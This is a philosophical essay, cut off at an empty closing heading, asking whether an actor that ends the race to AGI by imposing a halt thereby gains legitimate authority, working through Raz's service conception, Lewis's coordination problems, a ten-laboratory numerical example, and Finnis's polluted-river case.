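# Does ending the race to AGI by solving a coordination problem give an actor authority?

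## The argument and the ideas it uses

An AI race is a competition in which companies and states each try to build more powerful artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans do. A racer may continue even if it thinks the technology is dangerous, because if it stops alone, less careful racers will get there first. It might prefer that everyone stop, but it can't make the others do so.

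Suppose an actor ends the race to AGI by announcing or imposing a halt, meaning a stop or limit on AI development. This race-ending actor could be a state that controls the supply of advanced chips, a company far ahead of the others, a coalition of governments, or an AI system. The other racers may well comply out of fear, but do they also have a duty to comply?

One argument for the race-ending actor's authority is that the competitors already had reason to stop together, the actor gives them an obvious way to do it, and an actor that helps others do what they have reason to do gains a right to direct them on that matter. The argument draws on the legal philosophers Joseph Raz and John Finnis, who traced part of the law's authority to its ability to coordinate people. Both were writing about law and government, so applying their ideas to an AI race extends them and needs its own defence.

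### Power, permission and authority

A race-ending actor that can shut down its rivals' data centres has power over them. Using that power may not be morally permissible, and even if it is, the rivals may have no duty to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) makes these distinctions for states. A state has de facto authority if it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them think it has a right to rule. It has a liberty to rule if it is justified in giving and enforcing orders, whether or not anyone has a duty to obey. It has a power to impose duties if its orders change what people are morally required to do, as when a new speed limit of 55 miles an hour creates a duty to drive no faster than that. A full right to rule combines the liberty to rule and the power to impose duties with a claim on the subjects, who then owe the state their obedience.

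An actor can do a lot of good by force without having authority. Raz (1985), in *The Obligation to Obey*, imagines a government whose only job is to punish murder, child neglect and similar wrongs. Conscientious people would behave the same way without it. The government only gives everyone else a selfish reason to behave, by threatening and punishing them, and it can do that without having authority over them. By the same reasoning, a race-ending actor could be justified in forcibly stopping a reckless developer even if the developer had no duty to obey it.

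Threats create reasons to obey, so they are easy to confuse with authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts an example that the philosopher David Enoch borrowed from David Estlund. A dictator's child gives an order, and the father's government will respond with violence if people ignore it. People therefore have an excellent reason to do as the child says. Enoch uses the case to separate reasons that come from a genuine exercise of authority from reasons that arise in some other way.

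The difference would matter most to a racer that could cheat. A developer with a hidden data centre has little reason to fear a penalty. But legitimate authority is a right to give others directives that they have a duty to follow, so if the actor ordering the halt has it, that developer also has a duty to stop.

Writers on AI risk use the term "pivotal act" for a single action that ends the period in which someone could build catastrophically dangerous AI. An actor that permanently disabled all its rivals' hardware would perform one without needing anyone to obey it. The question of authority hardly arises there, because the rivals can't choose whether to stop. It arises when a halt works at least partly because the racers comply with it.

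### Raz's service conception

The basic idea of Raz's theory of legitimate authority, the service conception, is that an authority earns its position by helping its subjects act on reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls it the most prominent and influential theory on the subject. An everyday example is a legislator who tells drivers which side of the road to use. McBride (2011) treats this as a stock case in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*.

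Raz's dependence thesis requires directives to rest on reasons that already apply to their subjects and bear on what those subjects should do. For example, drivers have reason to avoid collisions before any legislator makes a traffic rule. A legislator who required driving on the right to enrich a relative's car factory would violate the thesis.

The central test is Raz's normal justification thesis. It holds that the normal way to show that one party has authority over another is to show that the subject would probably follow the reasons that apply to it better if it accepted the other party's directives as binding than if it worked from those reasons on its own. A traffic rule easily meets this test, because without it each driver trying to avoid collisions would have to guess what the others were going to do.

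According to Raz's claim of pre-emption, a legitimate directive binds its subject by replacing some of the subject's own reasons, not just adding to them. For example, a driver who notices that the left lane is smoother doesn't weigh the smoothness against the rule to keep right. Raz treats a duty as a reason to do as directed, combined with an "exclusionary" reason not to act on certain reasons to the contrary. The exclusion has limits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a manager's instruction can displace an employee's reason that another task would be more efficient, but not the reason that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. For a developer under a legitimate order to halt, the profit from one more training run would presumably be among the displaced reasons.

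Critics object that nobody can tell when to break a rule without doing the deliberation that the rule was meant to prevent. Raz answers that people should make exceptions in clear cases and otherwise not consider whether to break the rule.

The independence condition limits authority to matters on which acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. Driving on a particular side of the road is such a matter, since few people feel that choosing the side themselves is part of living their own life. But a panel of government psychologists wouldn't gain authority over anyone's friendships by being better at picking friends. It is fair to ask a race-ending actor whether setting a nation's technology policy is more like choosing a side of the road or choosing friends.

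The test applies to each subject separately. In Raz's example, the law has authority on drug safety over nearly everyone, but not over the world's greatest living expert on pharmaceuticals. Similarly, a halt could have authority over nine developers but not the tenth, which is a problem for anyone hoping to bind every developer in the race.

Raz also holds that reasons are facts. As Kirby explains, a person can have a reason to do something without believing that she has it. Much of the AI argument's scope depends on this, because a developer's sincere belief that it should race doesn't settle what it has reason to do. But it also raises the question of how the developer could recognise the authority. Raz revised parts of the theory in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), and Kirby quotes a further requirement from that essay, that subjects must be able to know that the authority is legitimate.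 Kirby also finds that other parts of Raz's work suggest otherwise, and Placani (2021) doubts that the requirement can feasibly be satisfied at all. The requirement would be demanding for an actor that ends the race. An AI system whose motives nobody can check, or a state that keeps its evidence of danger secret, might meet every other condition and fail this one.

### Coordination problems and salient solutions

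Raz thought the ability to secure coordination was a major factor, perhaps the main one, in making political authorities legitimate. "Coordination" has a technical meaning in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Raz says in a footnote that he doesn't intend that meaning, which he finds "narrow and artificial". Finnis also uses the word in a wide sense, which covers people who disagree about whether any scheme is worth having. The narrow meaning is still the best place to start, because it shows exactly what a conspicuous proposal can achieve.

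The idea of a coordination problem comes from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), and philosophers still start from it. *Convention for One Thought* (2026), for example, uses it to ask whether one person alone can have a convention. In one of Lewis's examples, two people want to meet and don't much care where, as long as they pick the same place. In another, a telephone call drops, and the connection will come back only if one caller rings again while the other waits.

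Lewis starts from the idea of an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody would have done better by changing his own choice alone. In a coordination equilibrium, nobody would have been better off if any one person, himself or someone else, had chosen differently. Lewis defines a coordination problem as a situation in which the parties' interests mostly coincide and there are at least two coordination equilibria where each party would do worse by switching alone. The definition requires at least two because, if there is only one and no serious conflict of interest, people who understand the situation will generally find it. In plainer terms, the parties have more than one workable joint solution, they all prefer any of these to no solution, and they need to choose the same one.

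People facing a coordination problem can agree on what to do if they can talk. The economist Thomas Schelling ran experiments with people who couldn't, and they often coordinated much better than chance. They chose the salient option, the one that stood out from the rest. Lewis stresses that the salient option needn't be the best one, and could even stand out for being bad. Each person has to notice it, expect the others to notice it, and expect the others to have the same expectation. Precedent can make an option salient. For example, people who found each other at a certain spot yesterday will probably go back there today.

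Several other situations look like coordination problems from a distance. What separates them is the order in which the parties rank the possible results.

| Situation | One party's ranking, best result first |
|---|---|
| Pure coordination | Both adopt scheme A or both adopt scheme B, equally good; they adopt different schemes |
| Coordination with conflicting favourites | Both adopt A; both adopt B; they adopt different schemes (the other party ranks B above A) |
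| Trust dilemma | Both stop; race while the other stops; both race; stop while the other races |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race while the other stops; both stop; both race; stop while the other races |
| Deadlock | Race while the other stops; both race; both stop; stop while the other races |

Game theorists also call the trust dilemma a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Lewis includes the stag hunt among his coordination problems. The racing version in the table falls just outside his definition because each racer would be glad to see the other drop out, which means the joint race isn't a coordination equilibrium. This reflects a real difference between the racers' problem and that of two people looking for a meeting place. The two people need a way to choose between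 equally good options, and a salient option gives them one. Racers in a trust dilemma already know which result is best but aren't confident that the others will stop.

Lewis thinks that the worse it is for a party to do its part while the others don't, the more confident it must be that they will. In one of his examples, a player should cooperate only if more than 90% sure that the other player will. In another, a millionaire offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him ten dollars, but he keeps whatever arrives if even one man fails to pay. Everyone would gain if all thousand paid, and everyone knows exactly what to do, but Lewis would keep his ten dollars. A state that expects a rival with AGI to dominate it is in a similar position, and a well-publicised halt with no means of checking on the others would probably not get it to stop.

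In a prisoner's dilemma, salience doesn't help. Each party does better by racing whatever the other does, so even complete certainty that the rival will stop is no reason to stop. The race-ending actor would have to use inspections and penalties to change the results of racing and stopping. Lewis makes a related remark about promises. If someone binds himself so strongly that he will keep his word whatever the others do, he has removed the coordination problem rather than solved it. Heavy penalties also remove the problem. They may be what the situation calls for, but the actor that imposes them is doing more than pointing out a solution. In a deadlock, the party doesn't want any joint stop, so a salient proposal doesn't help there either.

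Real halts would probably mix several of these. Racers who all want to stop could still disagree over the date, the permitted amount of computing power or the choice of inspectors. They would then face a problem of conflicting favourites within a trust dilemma. A race-ending actor that settled the terms would have solved the problem of conflicting favourites but not the trust dilemma. The argument is much stronger under some rankings than others, and which ranking best fits the actual AI race is a further question.

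### The argument in premises

With these ideas in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The racers have reason to stop together.
2. They cannot do so unaided.
3. The race-ending actor supplies a salient halt, one that each racer can expect the others to follow.
4. By following the halt, each racer acts better on the reasons it already has than it would by deciding for itself.
5. Therefore the race-ending actor has legitimate authority over the racers on this matter.

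The first premise concerns what the parties have reason to do, as Raz does, while the table ranks what they want. In a trust dilemma, the two can easily match. In a deadlock, the racer wants to race, so defending the premise requires an independent argument that the racer is mistaken about its reasons.

The step from 4 to 5 isn't a strict deduction even on Raz's own terms, because, as McBride notes, Raz says that satisfying the normal justification thesis is neither necessary nor sufficient for authority. The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that the thesis can't establish authority at all. He gives the example of a financial expert whose instructions would leave a client with a better retirement than the client's own choices would. The client would be wise to follow them, but the expert has no standing to order the client to invest. Raz agrees that the expert lacks this standing but denies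 that the case satisfies the thesis. Once the expert has spoken, the client knows which fund is best, and the instruction adds nothing to that knowledge. Raz contrasts this with instructions that coordinate people or draw a precise line where the reasons leave it vague. His reply supports the race-ending actor's case, since the halt would let the racers know what the others are going to do and would set a precise limit that even an expert couldn't have worked out from the facts.

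The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a more troubling case from the philosopher Thomas Christiano. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would run it worse than anyone else they could find. By following their orders he slows weapons production, as he has reason to do, so the normal justification thesis seems to imply that the Nazis have authority over him, which hardly anyone will accept. Nathan Adams proposes adding that an authority must be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with directing others. Another view is that authority can exist only within a minimally just scheme of cooperation. If either is right, premises 1 to 4 could all be true of an actor that ended the race, and it could still lack authority because it did so in order to rule the others afterwards.

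A racer can also resist the conclusion more modestly, by granting that the halt does enormous good and that this is a reason to comply, but treating it as one reason to weigh among others. Leslie Green and Raz himself have both argued, against theories that derive the duty to obey from the good that a state does, that a good result seems to supply an ordinary reason rather than one that displaces the rest. *Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality* (2019) similarly argues that the need to solve coordination problems in the wide sense doesn't imply a need for legitimate authority of Raz's kind.

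Different cases test different parts of the argument. Raz's example of a ban on barbecues tests premise 4 in conditions about as favourable to it as possible. Finnis's polluted river challenges premise 1, since some of the people along it want no scheme at all. The cases of someone directing traffic and of an army occupying a country concern the final step, where the question is whether effectiveness, the actual ability to settle a coordination problem, is enough for authority. Models of two states racing to superintelligence bear on the first three premises together, because their results depend on how the states rank the outcomes. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, tests premise 3 because the actor offering to end the race was also ahead in it. The AI companies' calls in 2026 for a joint slowdown test premise 2, since racers who can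 arrange a halt among themselves don't need anyone to arrange it for them. Developers and states that prefer to race are the hardest test for premises 1 and 4, because the argument works only if they have reason to accept a halt they don't want.

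## The barbecue ban: Raz's coordination argument

Raz gives the example of a beauty spot that all its visitors have reason to preserve. It would stay in better condition if none of them lit barbecues, but everyone does. The damage is so bad that one more barbecue makes no difference at all, so a visitor who goes without gives up a pleasant lunch for nothing. Then the government bans barbecues except in a few designated places. Raz thinks the visitor now has a duty to obey, because the ban might reverse the trend.

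The ban changes what other visitors are likely to do, and so what one visitor's restraint can achieve, but it doesn't change the value of the countryside. Raz thinks visitors have a duty to refrain if the ban is likely to make barbecues so much rarer that one person's restraint makes a difference, however little. He calls this duty prima facie, meaning that contrary considerations can override it.

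This argument has the same form as the AI argument, with visitors in place of developers and a ban in place of a halt, but the circumstances are very favorable to it. The visitors share a goal, the sacrifice is small, and the government already makes rules for them. If helping people coordinate doesn't give the government authority here, it is very unlikely to give an actor authority over states that distrust one another.

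### What the ban adds that expertise can't

Raz compares the ban with a case in which authority rests on knowledge. A worker uses tools that could injure passers-by, and government experts have written rules about which equipment to use and what precautions to take. Their judgment is much more reliable than the worker's, so he has a duty to follow it. Raz says the law in such cases is like a knowledgeable friend. The worker could sometimes consult another friend instead, or spend the time and money to solve the problem himself.

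An ecologist who understands the damage from barbecues better than anyone in government still can't repair it by giving up her own. The government's contribution is to get large numbers of people to act together, which her knowledge can't do. Raz therefore expects some duties based on coordination, such as the duty to pay tax, to apply equally to all citizens, while duties based on expertise vary from person to person. This helps the race-ending actor with the worry that its halt might bind nine developers but not the tenth. A developer that understood AI risk better than anyone would not be bound by a halt based on superior knowledge, but it would be bound by one based on coordination, because understanding the danger doesn't make the other nine stop.

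Raz also describes a duty to obey that involves no authority on the matter in question. He imagines opposing his government's nuclear power policy and blocking the roads to the construction sites. He thinks he would have a duty not to block them, because a successful blockade would encourage others to coerce the government and so make it harder for a reasonably just government to do its job. But a foreign state could have the same reason not to undermine that government, even though it isn't subject to the government's authority. A halt could easily create duties of this sort. A state might have good reason not to wreck a working halt, yet owe the race-ending actor no obedience. Showing that everyone ought to comply therefore isn't enough to show that the actor has authority.

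The coordination argument also may not cover every case of AI development. The reasons for going without a barbecue depend on what others do, whereas the reasons against murder, or against recklessly endangering people, apply with full force whether or not anyone else respects them. If a single training run carries a serious risk of killing people who never agreed to it, then it resembles the reckless use of tools, and the developer should stop even if its rivals don't. Announcing a halt would add little to that duty. The argument better fits a developer whose stopping alone would achieve nothing because a rival would build the same system a few months later.

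Even for that developer, Raz's argument doesn't support obeying every detail. Lawmakers write coordinating rules so that people can understand them and officials can enforce them without corruption or harassment. Someone who understands the situation will often have reason to do more than the rule requires, and will sometimes have no reason to follow a part that is there only for simplicity. Under a cap on computing power, a developer with an unusually efficient and dangerous method might need to stop well below the limit, while another might have a harmless project above it. On Raz's view, the harmless project has a claim to be exempt. But if several developers exempted themselves on such grounds, none could be confident that the others had stopped.

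### Ten laboratories

An example with invented numbers shows how an announcement could change what a laboratory has reason to do. Suppose ten laboratories must all stop work to avert a disaster. Each loses 1 by stopping, whatever the others do, and averting the disaster is worth 20 to each. If even one carries on, the disaster happens and those that stopped have still lost 1.

Let *q* be the probability that the other nine all stop. A laboratory that stops can expect to gain 20*q* − 1 compared with carrying on, so it does better by stopping only if *q* is above 5%. If each of the other nine is 70% likely to stop, and they decide independently, *q* is 0.7 to the ninth power, or about 4%. The laboratory then has reason to carry on, even though it would gladly give up 1 to avert the disaster and thinks that each of its rivals will probably stop.

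Now someone announces a halt, and each laboratory comes to think each of the others is 95% likely to stop. The probability that all nine others will stop rises to about 63%, and the expected gain from stopping is 11.6, although the costs and the disaster are unchanged.

| Chance that each other laboratory stops | Chance that all nine stop | Expected gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | −0.96 |
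| 70% | 4.0% | −0.19 |
| 72% | 5.2% | +0.04 |
| 90% | 38.7% | +6.75 |
| 95% | 63.0% | +11.60 |

The tipping point is just under 72%. If the laboratories all know that they consider one another 70% likely to stop, each can work out that the others have no reason to stop, and its confidence in them should fall. Above the tipping point, each can work out that the others do have reason to stop, and its confidence should rise. An announcement that moved everyone from 70% to 75% could in principle be enough to make confidence keep rising.

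Making the announcement public also matters. The 4% figure assumes that the nine decide independently. If they would all base their decisions on the same announcement, and so either all stop or all carry on, then a 70% chance that each one stops is also a 70% chance that all nine stop, and stopping is clearly worthwhile. Ten private letters wouldn't have this effect, because no laboratory would know that the others had received one.

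The example favours the race-ending actor by giving no prize to a laboratory that races while the rest stop. Suppose being the only racer is worth *w* after allowing for the disaster. Stopping is then better only if *q*(20 − *w*) is above 1. With a prize of 10, the required probability doubles to 10%, but the announcement still raises *q* well above that. With a prize above 19, racing is better at any level of confidence, and the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma. An announcement also can't help if one of the ten is certain to refuse to stop, since *q* is then zero for everyone else.

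Each laboratory in this example is decisive if the others stop, which makes its reason to comply unusually strong. A single picnicker is hardly ever decisive. One person's disobedience usually has no discernible effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a general difficulty for theories that base a duty to obey on what people achieve together. Christopher Wellman responds with a principle of fairness, on which people who benefit from others' restraint in a reasonably just scheme owe their own share. Robert Nozick's counterexample is a neighbourhood where residents take turns entertaining everyone over a loudspeaker. Someone who has enjoyed the broadcasts doesn't seem to owe a turn. Defenders of the principle reply that it binds people without their agreement only when the benefit is indispensable, as safety from disaster presumably is, unlike entertainment. Raz himself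 doubts that fairness can create such a duty. He denies that an act can be unfair if it harms nobody and doesn't impede any public good.

So the two examples differ when someone cheats in secret. After the ban has worked, a visitor who lights a barbecue behind a hedge may do no detectable harm, and it's hard to see what reason he has to refrain unless the ban has authority over him. A laboratory that carries on in a hidden data centre causes the disaster, so it has an excellent reason to stop whether or not anybody has the right to give it orders.

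### Whether a signal is enough

One can object that coordination requires only a signal, not an authority. People who know they face a pure coordination problem already want to do whatever the others do, so once a signal picks out one option, they will follow it for their own reasons. A binding command is supposed to displace a person's reasons for doing something else, but in a pure coordination problem nobody has such reasons once it's clear what the others will do. Drivers who learned that everyone else was about to keep right would keep right too, whoever told them.

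Gans (1981), in *The Normativity of Law and Its Co-ordinative Function*, explained the binding force of legal rules by the law's role in coordinating people, drawing on Lewis's account of salience. Philosophers had usually appealed to morality or sanctions, or had treated "legal duty" as a term of art. Ullmann-Margalit (1981) replied in *Is Law a Co-ordinative Authority?*, and the two disagreed partly about what coordination is for. In an example from her earlier work, guests at a social occasion want to dress alike so that nobody is embarrassed. Gans counted avoiding embarrassment as a goal of their coordination. Ullmann-Margalit answered that it might be a noble purpose but wasn't a cooperative goal.

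The objection that a signal is enough is strongest for guests like these. Once they know that the others will wear black, they will too, and an order would add nothing. But the laboratories want more than to match one another, and any that stops alone is worse off. Like the racers in a trust dilemma, they need to be confident that the others will stop too.

The race-ending actor could raise that confidence from 70% to 95% when a stranger shouting "stop" couldn't, because the laboratories might believe that the actor can catch cheats, that its earlier announcements worked, or that the other laboratories regard it as entitled to decide. In the last case, belief in the actor's authority helps make the signal effective, and it would do so even if the belief were false. The actor would have de facto authority, but its success in coordinating the laboratories wouldn't show that the authority was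 legitimate.

Much coordination happens without even that much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) cites market prices, which people respond to without being commanded, and nuclear deterrence, which guided states during the Cold War and generated norms although it wasn't a legal system. The entry also describes Enoch's rival to Raz's account of obligation. On this view, what Raz calls exclusionary reasons are cases in which a directive changes the facts and so triggers reasons that people already had. The ten laboratories fit that description very well. Each already had a reason to stop if the other nine were likely enough to stop, and the announcement met that condition.

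### Recognising the problem

Raz answered Leslie Green and other critics in his 1989 essay "Facing Up". Regan (1990), in *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of "Obey"*, sets out the part of his answer about coordination. As game theorists normally understand it, people are in a coordination problem only if all of them know the basic situation and want to coordinate, know that the others know this and want it too, and so on. Recognising a coordination problem is therefore itself a coordination problem, because the people willing to take part have to identify one another and know that they have done so. Raz suggested that helping with this earlier step is a central part of what governments contribute.

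AI developers may well be stuck at the earlier step. Suppose all ten laboratories privately fear the disaster and would stop if the rest did. But each sees only its rivals' confident publicity and puts the chance that any one of them would stop at 50%. The chance that all nine would stop is then about 0.2%. Each laboratory would therefore say that its rivals were determined to race, without recognizing that it faced a coordination problem. An actor that questioned all ten in confidence and published the answers would do them a great service even before it proposed a halt.

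Regan agrees with Raz about this. He met the same difficulty in his earlier work on cooperation among utilitarians, where the steps by which cooperators identify one another gave his decision procedure what he calls its "repellent complexity". But he denies that this difficulty makes a directive binding. Regan distinguishes indicative reasons, which are signs that other reasons exist, from intrinsic reasons, which matter in themselves. A forecast of rain is an indicative reason to take an umbrella. Regan accepts that a directive which coordinates people may be more than a sign, since it can cause some of the facts that people then have reason to act on, for example by making one option salient. But he argues that the directive still owes its importance to its causal connection with such facts.

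One way to test his claim is to separate the directive from its effects. Suppose hackers forge the announcement of a halt, and the laboratories come to think one another 95% likely to stop. The expected gain from stopping is still 11.6, although nobody with authority has ordered a halt. Now suppose a fully legitimate body issues a real order, but each laboratory is convinced that the others haven't heard it. Their confidence in one another stays at 70%, and stopping still isn't worthwhile. In both cases, whether a laboratory has reason to stop depends on what it can expect of the others.

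Regan thinks Raz virtually admits the point, because "Facing Up" allows individuals to ignore a coordinating practice that the government tries to introduce if it doesn't catch on. Raz had already told Finnis something similar about schemes that people no longer follow. A defender of Raz can answer that authority in his theory always depends on how well it serves its subjects, so a directive that fails to coordinate anyone never had authority. The forged announcement is a harder case for Raz. Until somebody exposes the forgery, it gives the laboratories as much reason to stop as a genuine announcement would, but the forgers plainly have no right to obedience.

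### Advice, requests and commands

In *Challenging Authority*, Hurd (1991) attacks the idea of a binding command. Advice, she argues, is evidence about reasons that someone already has, while a request adds a new reason, which other reasons may outweigh. A person who issues a command claims that it pre-empts those other reasons, in Raz's sense. Hurd's example is a driver waiting at a red light at 2 a.m. on an empty road with perfect visibility. The driver has nobody to coordinate with, but still feels bound to wait.

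Hurd asks how it could be rational to do something solely because someone commanded it. If a command were enough to make an act rational, it would be rational to quit one's job or fly a kamikaze mission whenever someone ordered it. If the act has to meet some further standard, the command alone doesn't justify it. Raz's defenders can reply that people weigh the reasons at an earlier stage, when they ask whether an authority is legitimate and is acting within its limits, but Hurd rejects that two-stage picture.

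Hurd's objection doesn't depend on coordination. If she is right, the expert safety rules don't bind anybody either, so her objection gives no separate ground for doubting the barbecue ban. Her distinctions are still useful because they suggest other forms a halt could take. A respected safety institute might advise the ten laboratories to stop. If each laboratory knew that the others generally took the institute's advice, the advice could raise their confidence as much as an order would. Hurd has argued more generally elsewhere that the law could coordinate people even if it had only the authority of an expert.

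She also reports a reply from the philosopher Larry Alexander. If people knew that the law was only advice, they would occasionally disagree with it and act on their own judgment, and their mistakes might be more serious than the lawmakers'. If so, people would have reason to want an institution that demanded compliance and claimed authority, even if it had none.

### Authority or a megaphone

Alexander's reply is especially strong when no one benefits unless everyone complies. Suppose the ten laboratories must stay stopped for two years to avert the disaster. Each reconsiders every three months, and each time it is 95% likely to stay stopped. The chance that the other nine all last a year is 0.95 to the 36th power, or about 16%. The chance that they all last two years is about 2.5%, which is below the 5% that makes stopping worthwhile. A laboratory that foresaw this would have no reason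 to stop. The laboratories could keep the halt going if they all treated it as settled and didn't reconsider whenever a new result made racing look attractive.

Here pre-emption would achieve something that a one-off signal can't. It also fits the normal justification thesis, since a laboratory prone to talking itself into restarting may follow its own reasons better if it treats the halt as binding. The halt needn't be absolutely binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories on which a duty creates only a presumption against acting on competing reasons, and a person can set that presumption aside under certain conditions. On such a theory, a laboratory might ignore a promising result of its own but reconsider if it had proof that a rival was cheating.

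But it doesn't follow that the halt is binding. Some try to prove that consent binds people by arguing that it would be good if it did. Regan objects to this argument, and the same objection applies here. The laboratories aren't bound just because they would be better off if they were. A single laboratory also gains nothing by treating the halt as settled while the other nine keep reconsidering it every quarter. It benefits only if it expects the rest to treat the halt as settled too, so the actor's authority would depend on much the same expectations as its signal did.

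If laboratories know their situation, want a joint stop and can trust themselves to keep to it, an actor that announces a halt mainly leads each of them to expect the others to stop. That could be immensely valuable, and each laboratory would have reason to comply for as long as the halt was working. But it would have the same reason if a newspaper report had created the same expectations, and nobody would think the report gave the newspaper a right to extend the halt or punish those who broke it.

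The case for authority is stronger where the laboratories can't rely on their own later judgment, or where somebody has to settle details that their reasons leave open, such as the starting date and the permitted amount of computing power. In these cases, Raz's argument can support a limited authority over laboratories that would act better by treating the terms as fixed, provided that enough of the others do the same. A company with this authority could tell its rivals when to switch off their training runs, but the same argument wouldn't justify its telling them who may build AGI afterwards.

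## The polluted river: Finnis on those who want no scheme

Raz's visitors all want to preserve the countryside, and the ten laboratories all want to avert the disaster. But some real racers may think that the danger is exaggerated, or that a halt would do more harm than good. Finnis gives a similar example of a farmer who lives beside a river and thinks the law against polluting it is a mistake.

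The river was originally Raz's example, from a 1979 book. As with the barbecues, restraint achieves something only if enough people join in. Raz thought that everyone has a moral reason to contribute, and that the law helps by publicly setting out what each person has to do. But on his view, people's reason to take part comes entirely from the fact that others are taking part, whether because of a law, because enthusiasts urged them to, or because the habit grew up by itself. Finnis (1985), in *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, objected that this takes too much agreement for granted. Clean water is one good among several, and reasonable people can disagree about how much of the others to give up for it.

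### Four regimes for one river

Finnis describes four ways of running the river.

| Regime | Benefits |
|---|---|
| Pure water | Scenery, recreation, plants and fish, and drinking water that needs little treatment |
| Free sewer | The cheapest waste disposal for producers, and no cost of policing |
| Unlimited dumping for a fee | Disposal for anyone who pays, with the money going to other drinking water, health services and perhaps other public spending |
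| Limited, policed dumping | Some fish, some enjoyment and few infections: less than with pure water, but much more than with the other two |

He then supposes that a quarter of the population favours each of the four regimes. If people follow only the regime they favour, none of them brings any significant benefit. The water will still be unfit to drink if only a quarter of the factories stop dumping. Cleaning the river requires nearly uniform conduct from people who disagree about what that conduct should be. Finnis concludes that this uniformity can come only from near-unanimous acceptance that some procedure has settled the question.

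The free sewer doesn't fit this argument as well as the others. Finnis says it involves coordination only to a limited extent. If the other three groups can't agree, the factories will go on dumping, and the people who wanted a free sewer will have most of what they wanted. An AI race has the same asymmetry. The river regimes correspond roughly to a ban on training more powerful systems, no limits at all, unlimited training for anyone who pays into a safety fund, and training under an inspected cap. If nobody agrees, there will be no limits, so a developer who prefers to race doesn't need to persuade anybody. A developer who would happily accept the cap might still prefer racing to the ban.

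Voting doesn't reliably identify a regime that people prefer to all the others. Finnis cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem, on which any fair method of combining individual preferences will sometimes produce a cycle. Suppose three equally large groups rank three of the regimes. The anglers like pure water best, then limited dumping, then the fee. The taxpayers put the fee first because it raises money, pure water second because a total ban is easy to police, and limited dumping last. The farmers like limited dumping best, then the fee, then pure water. Pure water beats limited dumping by two groups to one, limited dumping beats the fee by two to one, and the fee beats pure water by two to one. Whatever the legislature chooses, two thirds of the population would have preferred some other regime. So if its choice has authority, the reason can't be that the population wanted it most.

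### What the game-theoretic model leaves out

In the coordination problems Lewis described, all the parties prefer any of the solutions to none, so nobody is in the farmer's position. Finnis thinks that once one solution stands out, deviating from it would be so irrational that it isn't even an intelligible choice. That makes the game-theoretic model a poor guide to law, since people have motives to break laws all the time. Many people along the river prefer no scheme to any of the salient ones. In the earlier table of rankings, they are closest to the racer in a deadlock.

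The prisoner's dilemma does allow for deviation. But as Finnis points out, a purely self-interested player has an incentive to support enforceable rules and then break them secretly. A developer who reasoned like this would campaign for a treaty and keep a hidden data centre running. Finnis thinks people can escape the dilemma if they value a fair outcome for its own sake and have some procedure for reaching it. Altruism isn't generally an adequate substitute. If two people can each give up 2 so that the other gains 1, and each cares only about the other, both will do it and end up 1 worse off.

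Finnis keeps the term "coordination problem" but widens its meaning. For him, people have a coordination problem if acting together would bring many of them large benefits they couldn't otherwise get, if they share enough of an interest to make some scheme for doing so attractive, and if the difficulty is to select a scheme in a way that gets people to follow it. This definition doesn't require each person to prefer every scheme to none. He adds that a group can coordinate only through unanimity or authority. Even when people exchange promises, either their unanimity must last until they have done what they promised, or someone must have the authority to hold them to it.

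In this wide sense, an AI race could be a coordination problem even if several of the racers would rather race. That makes the first premise of the AI argument easier to defend and the fourth harder. A solution's salience alone gives no reason to comply to a party that prefers no solution, so any duty that party has to comply must come from something else.

### The farmer's reasons to comply

The farmer objects to cleaning up the river because it would cost him money, but also because he thinks it would be bad for the national economy. The country would have to compensate landowners along the banks and pay for other ways to dispose of waste, while its exporters competed with foreign firms that faced no such rules. Finnis thinks the farmer has no sufficient reason to go along with environmentalists who campaign for clean rivers, or even with the government if it does the same. Nor does he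 have one if more and more of his neighbours stop polluting, since the farmer thinks they are making a mistake.

Then the legislature passes a law against pollution. The farmer still thinks it's a bad policy, but he now also has to consider how he benefits when other people obey the law. Other laws stop his neighbours from burning down his buildings and make buyers pay for his produce, and other people's taxes support the prices he gets. It is therefore fair for him to accept the burdens that the law puts on him, even if he could do better by secretly dumping his waste. He also thinks that votes by elected representatives are a fair way to settle national questions, and he expects the losers to obey when his side wins.

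Finnis thinks this reasoning supports a law, though not a campaign, because the law is a "seamless web" whose subjects may not pick and choose which parts to follow. It connects the farmer with everyone whose conduct has affected him, or will affect him when he changes his occupation, retires or falls ill. It also connects him with the environmentalists who pushed for the new law, because they bear legal burdens of their own for the good of the same community. Finnis also thinks a good legal system can settle new problems quickly and clearly, with stable and general rules that officials enforce impartially. The farmer and the environmentalists share an interest in keeping such a system going, even if they don't share an interest in the river.

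The farmer can't assume that his wins and losses will even out. Finnis mentions the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's proof that most voters can be in the minority on most issues. Suppose five people vote on three proposals. Two of them support all three, and each of the other three supports a different one. Every proposal passes by three votes to two, but three of the five people have lost two votes out of three. So the farmer's reason to comply has to rest on the fairness of the procedure and on the protection the law gives him whether he wins or loses.

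In his later *Philosophy of Law*, Finnis (2011) adds that fairness requires people who have benefited from others bearing the burden of following rules to take their turn now. He treats the duty to obey the law as presumptive, so a person can be justified in breaking the law if he has a serious enough moral responsibility to do otherwise, or if what the law requires or how lawmakers adopted it is seriously unjust. For instance, the farmer would have a strong complaint about a law that banned dumping by everyone except the factory owners who drafted it.

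### Raz's replies

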